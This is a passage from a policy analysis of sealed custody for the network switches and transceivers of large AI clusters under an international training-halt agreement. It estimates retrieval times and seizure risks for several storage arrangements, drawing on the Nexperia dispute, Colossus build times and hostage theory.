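Suppose the UAE took control of 100,000 American-owned accelerators. American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad, as an article in Lawfare notes, so the US government would have to act through export controls and through the companies that operate and supply the machines.

Cutting off spare parts works slowly. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and the host could replace none, about 90,000 would still work after two years. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory compare a country in this position to one that buys combat aircraft it cannot build (Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026)). A determined buyer can keep such aircraft flying for decades, as Iran did with its American F-14 fighters after its 1979 revolution ended American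 support, partly by stripping some aircraft to repair others.

Ending software support could work faster. An operator running the machines from abroad could lock its accounts and withdraw its encryption keys within hours. The host's engineers would then have to wipe the machines and install other software, which would probably take days or weeks. After that, the old drivers would keep working without updates.

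Withholding new chips would probably hurt a host most, since the UAE plans to receive 500,000 a year. If a host received no new chips and computing power elsewhere grew at the rate Gan assumes, its share of the world total would fall to about a sixteenth of its starting level within two years. Just Security predicted that the United States could withdraw export licences if it thought a Gulf state had broken the terms, and that the Gulf states would turn to Chinese suppliers if they fell out with Washington. China could not have replaced the American chips in 2025. Its main manufacturer was expected to make about 400,000 AI chips that year, all weaker than Nvidia's best and too few for China's own needs. Chinese output has probably grown since, which weakens the threat of withholding American chips.

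The threat to cut off supplies also works only if the host can keep them by leaving the hardware alone. A host that expects to lose them anyway has less reason to do so. In November 2026, 18 months after announcing the campus in Abu Dhabi, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He had not yet told his staff, and it was unclear how the tax would be enforced, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

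### Nexperia: control by law, retaliation by supply

A real case arose in the Netherlands in 2025, though it involved a company rather than a data centre. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, which let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an outside administrator.

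Wingtech kept its title to the shares but lost the power to decide what the company did, and no soldiers or police had to occupy a factory. A government could likewise leave the ownership of sealed hardware unchanged but forbid its export in an emergency. An agreement on networking gear would need an immunity clause at least as broad as the fuel bank's, and the clause should also rule out export bans and the appointment of administrators.

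China responded within days, banning exports of many finished products from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. About 70% of the company's chips went to China for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. Carmakers around the world soon faced shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. At the end of October, Nexperia's European side stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese plant.

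After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met on 30 October, China began to allow some exports again. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. Supply pressure had only a partial effect, because the court's measures stayed in force and Wingtech did not get its company back. A government that wants to settle may be unable to undo its courts' decisions.

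The case also suggests how a rival might put pressure on a custodian. Court papers show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to be replaced for the company to escape American export restrictions. The minister denied acting under American pressure. Whatever his reasons, a friendly country with reliable courts took control of a Chinese owner's property while the United States was asking for changes at the company. China would have this in mind if someone proposed storing its switches in a European warehouse.

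### A store has no supplies to cut off

China could hurt Nexperia because the company needed Chinese packaging every week. A running AI cluster also needs parts, engineers and customers, so a host that seized it would lose much of the income that made it attractive. Switches stored in crates need no parts, engineers or customers, so if the host refuses to return them, the owner cannot make them less useful by withholding support.

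A host also gains less by taking the switches for its own use. Countries that buy accelerators normally buy networks for them, so a second network adds little unless the first is also under seal. The network in the earlier example connects 65,536 accelerators, less than 3% of the number planned for Abu Dhabi.

A host can profit from refusing to return the equipment even if it never uses the devices, because the owner needs them back. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, calculate that a year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A cluster of 65,536 H100s would be nearly that size, drawing about 92 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Losing only the network switches would cost the owner less than a delayed data centre, because the accelerators could still run existing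 models. But a government that feared its rival was pulling ahead might pay far more than the commercial loss to get its switches back, and the rival might pay the host to keep them.

Sealed storage makes the host less tempted to steal the hardware outright, but it also makes refusing to return it easier. The host has almost no reason to misbehave for years, until the owner asks for the hardware back, which is also when a delay would harm the owner most.

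Any threat to cut off supplies would have to concern goods outside the store, such as chips for the host's own data centres. A host that is building many data centres has much to lose from an embargo, but it also has the accelerators to use seized gear. A host with few accelerators lacks that reason to seize the gear, but it would lose little from a chip embargo. The threat is also weaker if only one rival can carry it out, because the other could replace the missing supplies as a reward for keeping the gear locked up.

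Withholding a host's fee might deter it more reliably from keeping the hardware. The owners could pay the fee into an account outside the host country each year and release the total only after the hardware was returned. At $20 million a year, the host would have $200 million at stake after ten years, when the hardware would be worth little. It would have only $20 million at stake in the first year, so the owners would need to deposit a larger sum at the start.

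## Calculating retrieval time and seizure risk for each custodian

A fee can give a host a reason to return sealed hardware on time, but both rivals also need to know how long a return would take. No known case shows this, so we estimate it by adding up the time for each step. Published build times help us estimate installation and testing. Most of the other figures are assumptions, which readers can replace if they have better estimates.

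### Five steps and a shortcut

An owner that wants its gear back has to get through five steps:

1. Consent or seizure: the release authority agrees, or somebody breaks the seals.
2. Loading: workers count the devices, check them against the register and put them on lorries.
3. Transport: the gear travels to the cluster by road, air or sea.
4. Reinstallation: technicians mount the switches, plug in the transceivers and connect the cables.
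5. Testing: engineers find the faulty links and fix them until the cluster can train.

If the gear was abroad, the owner may also want to check it for tampering before using it.

Together these steps make up the retrieval time. But an owner that can get other switches sooner will not wait for the sealed ones. It would have to install and test the substitutes too, so a store can only lengthen the time before installation begins:

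*Delay = the shorter of (consent + loading + transport + tampering checks) and (delivery of substitutes), plus reinstallation and testing.*

The calculation assumes that substitutes take 30 to 180 days to arrive. A government might get them in 30 days by taking switches from ordinary data centres on its territory. Ordering from a manufacturer with a full order book could take 180 days. The store would not delay a state that had hidden a second network before the agreement took effect, because that state would not need to wait for substitutes.

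A cluster built with switches from ordinary data centres might train models more slowly. NVIDIA (2024) claims that its own Ethernet equipment sustains 95% of the possible data throughput in a very large cluster, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. NVIDIA sells the faster equipment, so the gap may be smaller, and a cheating state would have a working cluster even at 60%.

### The gear of one large cluster

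The example cluster has 65,536 accelerators and three layers of 64-port switches. Each switch in the bottom layer connects 32 accelerators and uses its other 32 ports for links to the middle layer, so the bottom layer needs 2,048 switches. The middle layer has another 2,048. Switches in the top layer use all their ports for links downwards, so 1,024 are enough. The total is 5,120, which agrees with the formula in *Benchmarking Quantum Data Center Architectures* (2026) of 5*k*²/4 switches for a network of this type built from *k*-port switches.

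The cluster has 65,536 links between the accelerators and the bottom layer of switches, and the same number between each pair of neighbouring layers, for a total of 196,608. If every link is optical and has a transceiver at each end, the cluster has 393,216 transceivers. The earlier price of $440 million covered only the 262,144 transceivers between switches. The real number of transceivers would probably be lower because, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, builders often use cheaper copper cables inside a building.

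Suppose a boxed switch takes up 0.15 cubic metres and weighs 35 kg, and a packed transceiver takes up 0.2 litres and weighs 150 grams. The whole network then comes to about 850 cubic metres and 240 tonnes. It would need 16 forty-foot containers, or three large cargo aircraft carrying up to 100 tonnes each.

The fibres between the racks could stay in place. *RNG* (2026), a paper on large data-centre networks, describes a design in which builders can lay nearly all the cables before the racks arrive, so it is normal for a cable to have no switch at either end. Leaving the fibres in place saves weeks of work for any owner reinstalling the hardware, whether or not the agreement allows it.

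The labour estimate uses two assumed working speeds. A well-prepared crew might need one person-hour per switch and two minutes per transceiver, including cleaning and connecting the fibre, for a total of about 18,200 person-hours. That is five days for 400 technicians working ten hours a day. A crew that needs two hours per switch and five minutes per transceiver would need 43,000 person-hours, or 54 days for 100 technicians working eight hours a day.

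### How fast companies have built clusters

The fastest published example is Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It also has a three-layer network. Musk wrote that the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

The 19 days are the better guide to retrieval time, because a cluster that has lost only its network still has its building, power and accelerators. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, find that the time needed to get power matters most to the economics of a new data centre. An owner with sealed gear has already waited for that power. xAI also saved time by taking over an abandoned factory that had most of its permits, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special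 Compute Zones*, whereas permits for a new European data centre often take more than 48 months.

A crew working at the rate of 100,000 GPUs in 19 days would install 65,536, including the racks and servers, in about 12 and a half days. Five days for the network alone is therefore ambitious but possible. The comparison has two weaknesses. In notes on Colossus, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood traces both build times to NVIDIA, which supplied the network and had reason to advertise its speed. NVIDIA also doesn't say how many of the GPUs were connected when training began.

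Other projects took longer. The cloud company CoreWeave began building one of the first H100 clusters in January and used it for a record training test that June. Those five months probably include waiting for new chips, so they are an upper limit on installation time.

Colossus also provides a rough check on how long it would take to obtain and install substitute hardware. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by an installation company, reports that the expansion to 200,000 GPUs took another 92 days. If that is right, xAI received and installed another 100,000 GPUs with their network in about three months. It may have ordered them well before, and it was a favoured customer, though suppliers might also favour a government in a hurry.

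### Why testing takes time

The AI company Imbue set up a cluster of 4,088 H100s with 320 switches in three layers, almost exactly one-sixteenth the size of the example and with the same number of accelerators per switch. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* reports that the wiring plan for the top layer was faulty, so the cluster had eight separate networks instead of one until technicians rewired it. Many ports then produced errors or kept failing and recovering, but only under load, so the engineers wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. At one point, about 10% of the network had problems.

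If 10% of the links in the example needed cleaning and reseating, technicians would have nearly 20,000 to fix. At an assumed 15 minutes per link, this would take 400 technicians just over a day and 100 technicians about six. Some faults would appear only in the next round of tests, and one of Imbue's diagnostic runs could take 12 to 24 hours to find a problem. The calculation therefore allows 3 to 30 days for testing. Gear that has worked in the same cluster before should have fewer wiring mistakes than Imbue's new equipment, though packing and unpacking may damage some of it.

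### The totals

The remaining steps, consent and transport, depend on who holds the hardware. The range for consent is 1 to 30 days for a national store; the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice to move chips. An international body might need 7 to 90 days; the upper figure is the notice the fuel bank must give before exporting its property. The range for a third country is 2 to 180 days, because it could be quicker if it had promised to return the hardware on request, as Turkey did in the Tehran Declaration, or much slower if its ministries and courts got involved. Transport from abroad takes 2 days by air and up to 35 by sea.

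| Days | Beside the cluster | Elsewhere in the country | International store abroad | Third-country store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 1–30 | 1–30 | 7–90 | 2–180 |
| Loading | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Transport | 0–1 | 1–5 | 2–35 | 2–35 |
| Tampering checks | none | none | 0–30 | 0–30 |
| Reinstallation | 5–54 | 5–54 | 5–54 | 5–54 |
| Testing | 3–30 | 3–30 | 3–30 | 3–30 |
| **Retrieval with consent** | 10–120 | 11–124 | 18–244 | 13–334 |
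| **Retrieval without consent** | 9–91 | 10–95 | 13 to never | 13 to never |
| **Delay with consent, allowing for substitutes** | 10–120 | 11–124 | 18–244 | 13–264 |
| **Delay without consent, allowing for substitutes** | 9–91 | 10–95 | 13–264 | 13–264 |

An owner acting without consent needs at most a day to break the seals on hardware stored at home. For hardware stored abroad, the low estimate is 13 days, which assumes that the host secretly agrees to help and hands over the hardware within two days. If the host refuses, the owner has to buy substitutes, which takes 38 to 264 days, including installation and testing.

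Distance adds little to retrieval time. Flying the hardware from another continent takes perhaps two days, about a day longer than moving it by lorry from a depot in the same country. Storing it abroad slows a cheating owner mainly because another government can refuse to hand it over.

A fast crew needs eight days to install and test the hardware. With such a crew, a cheating owner could start training after nine days if the store were beside its cluster. If the store were abroad and the host refused to release the hardware, the owner would need 38 days with the fastest substitutes and 188 with the slowest. Foreign custody would therefore give the other parties between 29 and 179 extra days.

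The assumption that most affects retrieval time depends on the custody arrangement. If the hardware is stored at home and retrieved without consent, the low and high estimates are 82 days apart, and the speed of reinstallation accounts for 49 of those days. If it is stored abroad and the host refuses to release it, the gap is 226 days, and the delivery of substitutes accounts for 150 of them. Negotiators who chose foreign custody would add more delay by controlling sales of new switches than by moving the warehouse further away. For an honest owner with hardware in a third country, the host's decision contributes the widest range.

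In Gan's example, cooperation fails if an honest state needs more than about 150 days to recover its hardware. With air transport and a fast crew, the physical part of a return from abroad takes 11 days, which leaves more than four months to decide who cheated. By sea, with a slow crew and full tampering checks, the physical part alone takes 154 days. An honest owner should therefore keep a trained crew and a contract for cargo aircraft. The same crew would let an owner with hardware at home cheat within nine days, so a rival could accept these preparations more easily if the hardware were abroad.

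### What part of a network can do

An owner could start training models before the whole network is installed. The two-layer network of 96 switches for 2,048 accelerators would fit on one lorry, and 50 technicians could install it within three days on the same assumptions. Imbue trained models on 100 to 200 eight-GPU machines while it was still repairing the rest of its network.

If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the share of the network that an owner recovers would have the following effect. The figures don't include efficiency losses in larger clusters.

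| Gear recovered | Accelerators linked | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 in one pod | 226 days | 62 years |
| 96 switches | 2,048 | 14 days | 3.9 years |
| One-third | about 21,800 | 32 hours | 132 days |
| All 5,120 switches | 65,536 | 11 hours | 44 days |

Recovering only a third of the sealed gear, instead of all of it, would delay the owner by almost three more months on a training run a hundred times above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, but by less than a day on a run at the ceiling. Even a single pod, which doesn't need the sealed gear, could reach the ceiling in about seven and a half months. Sealed storage therefore works best against runs far above the ceiling, and inspectors would have to monitor small clusters by other means.

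Engineers can also build a usable network with fewer switches. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, with 122 switches where a normal three-layer network would have needed 200. Its builders split the machines into two zones and arranged the work so that only one pair of machines communicates between zones. At the same ratio of switches to accelerators, 65,536 accelerators would need about 800 switches, less than a sixth of the 5,120. Newer models might run badly on a network with so few switches.

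*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for much larger clusters. Most training traffic stays between nearby machines, so it makes little sense to pay for full bandwidth between all of them. If inspectors used the standard design to calculate how many switches a cluster needs, they would overestimate the number and leave a cheating owner with too many.

Scher and Thiergart wanted their bandwidth limits to make large training runs about 100 times slower. On the full example cluster, a run at the ceiling would then take 44 days instead of 11 hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take 12 years. They warn that 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run, so they suggest metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. If an agreement removed the switches but ignored such links, a run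 at the ceiling might take less than 44 days.

### Two ways custody can fail

Retrieval time matters only if somebody tries to take the hardware or refuses to return it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an owner decides to break the agreement. If its hardware is stored at home, the owner will almost certainly get it, and the chance of a breach over ten years is 40%. If the hardware is stored abroad and one host in five would hand it over, the yearly chance of a breach falls to 1%, or about 10% over ten years.

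But suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that an honest owner becomes entitled to get its hardware back, and that one host in five would wrongly refuse to return it. This adds another 1% risk a year, which hardly exists when the hardware stays at home. Over ten years, foreign custody in this example cuts the risk of a breach from 40% to 10% but creates a 10% risk that an honest owner is wrongly refused. A state would welcome that exchange for its rival's hardware but might not for its own. These probabilities are invented, and the record of custody isn't good enough to provide real ones.

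If an international body holds the hardware on foreign soil, both the body and the host country can refuse a retrieval request. If each wrongly rejects one honest request in ten, independently of the other, 81% of honest requests succeed, compared with 90% if the host decides alone. But the body's staff would report a seizure at once, and a host that overruled the body would offend many governments instead of one. Whether these advantages outweigh the extra chance of a refusal depends on how much the host values its reputation.

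### Gear as a hostage

Stored hardware works as a hostage if its owner forfeits it by breaking the agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling recalls that people once committed themselves by handing hostages to partners who distrusted them. He argues that where no court can award damages, hostages may be the only way enemies can strike a bargain. He describes nuclear deterrence as a modern version, in which each side can kill the other's population without taking custody of anyone.

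Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. Companies can safeguard a trading relationship through reciprocal commitments, which mostly involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. A factory built to serve one customer, for example, loses most of its value if the relationship ends.

Switches are a poor hostage by this standard, since their owner can buy the same model again. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a medieval case with the same weakness. King Stephen of England let John Marshal keep a castle temporarily because John promised to surrender it later, and Stephen took John's son William as a hostage. John prepared for a siege instead of surrendering. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated William's value to John, and he was unwilling to carry out his threat,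 so William survived.

For a state that wants to cheat, the sealed gear is worth at most the time and money needed to replace it. Replacement would take 30 days and cost $440 million, so losing the gear would hardly deter a government that expected a lasting lead in AI. The deterrent would be stronger if the agreement stopped manufacturers from selling replacements. Holding the accelerators would deter cheating even more, because they are harder to replace, but an owner that handed them over could no longer run its existing models.

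Game theorists call a threat credible only if carrying it out would still be in the threatener's interest when the time came. Stephen's threat failed this test, but a custodian's threat to keep the switches passes easily, since the custodian loses almost nothing by keeping them. The custodian's promise to return them is less credible, especially if the custodian is the owner's rival and gains from every day of delay.

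This makes it risky for two rivals to hold each other's gear. If the United States stored China's switches and China stored America's, either government could break the agreement without getting its own back. It could seize the other's switches from a warehouse on its own soil, probably make them work with its own cluster, and start training within 9 to 95 days, as with a national store. The other government could respond in the same way, which would end the halt.

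The exchange would work better if each rival held the other's switches while a third country held both sides' transceivers. Neither rival could then build a network from the hardware on its soil alone. But a state that could buy transceivers elsewhere could still build one with its rival's switches, and restraining both sides would depend mostly on the third country.

### Joint release

Under joint release, hardware can leave storage only if several parties agree. Under the five-vote rule suggested earlier, an owner whose rival objected would need the support of two of the three neutral states.

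If each neutral state judges a dispute correctly nine times out of ten, and they judge independently, different rules give these results:

| Who must agree | Honest requests granted | Dishonest requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral state | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three neutral states | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three neutral states | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| The rival | Almost none | Almost none |

A majority vote of the three neutral states would produce fewer wrongful releases and fewer wrongful refusals than a decision by a single state. Requiring all three to agree would nearly eliminate wrongful releases, but more than a quarter of honest owners would be refused. The advantage shrinks if the neutral states share intelligence or depend on the same great power, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

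The voters would also need evidence quickly. Schelling distinguishes ordinary inspection, which mostly looks for signs of cheating and finds none, from a crisis, in which each side has to show what it is doing. A joint-release rule could likewise require a state accused of hiding a cluster to open the suspected site within a few days, and the neutral states could treat a refusal as grounds for release. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, so an accusation about a large site could include a location to inspect.

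The parties could also release the gear in stages. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect to each other, as an alternative to fixed pods. The voters could raise such a cap by first returning enough gear for 2,000 accelerators, then more as the evidence became clearer. This would let an honest state recover some training capacity early and would reduce the damage from a mistaken vote.

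Joint release affects only the consent step, however many states must vote, and whoever controls the site can still ignore the vote. If the hardware is stored beside the cluster, its owner would gain at most a month by ignoring the vote, and would have the hardware whatever the outcome.

### Splitting the gear between stores

The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear stocks among several countries. The benefit of splitting AI hardware in the same way depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose an owner divides its hardware equally between three foreign stores, and each store has an independent 5% chance per year of being lost to the owner, for example because the host refuses to return the hardware. The chance of losing at least one store in a given year is then about 14%, while the chance of losing all three is about 0.01%.

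If each of three stores has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a given year, the owner has a 14.3% chance (1 − 0.95³) of losing at least one that year and a 0.0125% chance (0.05³) of losing all three. If everything were in one store, the chance of losing it would be 5%. Over ten years, the chance of losing at least one of the three rises to about 79%, and the chance of losing all three, not necessarily in the same year, rises to about 6%, compared with about 40% for a single store.

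An honest owner that can manage with two-thirds of its hardware would probably accept this. Its rival would worry instead that a host might secretly return the hardware. If each host has a 5% chance per year of doing so, the rival faces the same 14.3% annual risk that at least one will, and a third of the hardware is enough to reach the proposed ceiling in 32 hours. Equal shares therefore protect the owner better than they protect the rival.

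Splitting the hardware by type of part instead makes cheating harder but honest retrieval less reliable. If one country holds the switches and another the transceivers, a cheating owner needs both hosts to give in, which has a 0.25% chance of happening each year. An honest owner also needs both to cooperate, and the chance that at least one fails to is 9.75%. Either owner could buy the missing part.

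All these figures assume that what happens at one store does not affect the others. That is unlikely in a crisis:

- One great power might press all the hosts at once, or offer each of them the same reward.
- A regional war might damage several stores, as the Iranian strikes damaged AWS data centres that were meant to back each other up.
- Flights from different hosts might need the same country's airspace.
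- One flaw in the alarms or seals could affect every store that uses them.

Even a small risk shared by all three stores greatly raises the chance of losing everything. If each store's yearly risk stays at 5%, but one percentage point of it comes from a crisis that affects all three together, the chance of losing everything in a year rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, roughly 80 times as high. If the stores always failed together, the chance would be 5%, and splitting the hardware would only raise costs. Hosts on different continents, with different allies and suppliers, would be less likely to lose their stores together than three neighbours would.

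Another way to split the gear is to leave the switches with the owner and send only the transceivers abroad. On the earlier assumptions, the transceivers weigh about 59 tonnes and would fit into one cargo aircraft, so storage would be cheaper and an agreed return simpler. Sending only the long-range transceivers that connect different buildings would be a mistake, because the accelerators inside each building could still train together. Inspectors would also have to watch for copper cables, which could replace the transceivers on short links.

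### The options compared

Times are in days and include installation and testing. "Substitutes" means the owner would need 38 to 264 days because it cannot get its gear and has no hidden spares. The probabilities are the illustrative ones used above.

| Arrangement | Return to an honest owner, with consent | Return to an owner that breaks the agreement | Main risk for an honest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
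| National custody, beside the cluster | 10–120 | 9–91 | Its rival can take its own gear back just as quickly |
| National custody, elsewhere in the country | 11–124 | 10–95 | The same |
| International custody abroad | 18–244 | 13 if the host helps, otherwise substitutes | The body or the host refuses |
| Third-country custody | 13–264 | 13 if the host helps, otherwise substitutes | The host refuses, perhaps under pressure from the rival |
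| Rivals hold each other's gear | Up to the rival | 9–95, using the rival's gear | The rival refuses or uses the gear itself |
| Foreign store with joint release by neutral states | As for a foreign store, plus time to vote | 13 if the host ignores the vote, otherwise substitutes | A wrong vote, in 2.8% of disputes |
| Three foreign stores with equal shares | As for a foreign store | 13 for one-third of the gear if one host helps | Loses some gear in 14.3% of years, all of it in 0.0125% |
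| Switches and transceivers in different foreign countries | As for the slower store | 13 if both hosts help, otherwise substitutes for the missing part | Either host can block the return; at least one fails in 9.75% of years |
| Switches at home, transceivers abroad | As for a foreign store | 13 if the host helps, otherwise substitute transceivers | The host refuses |
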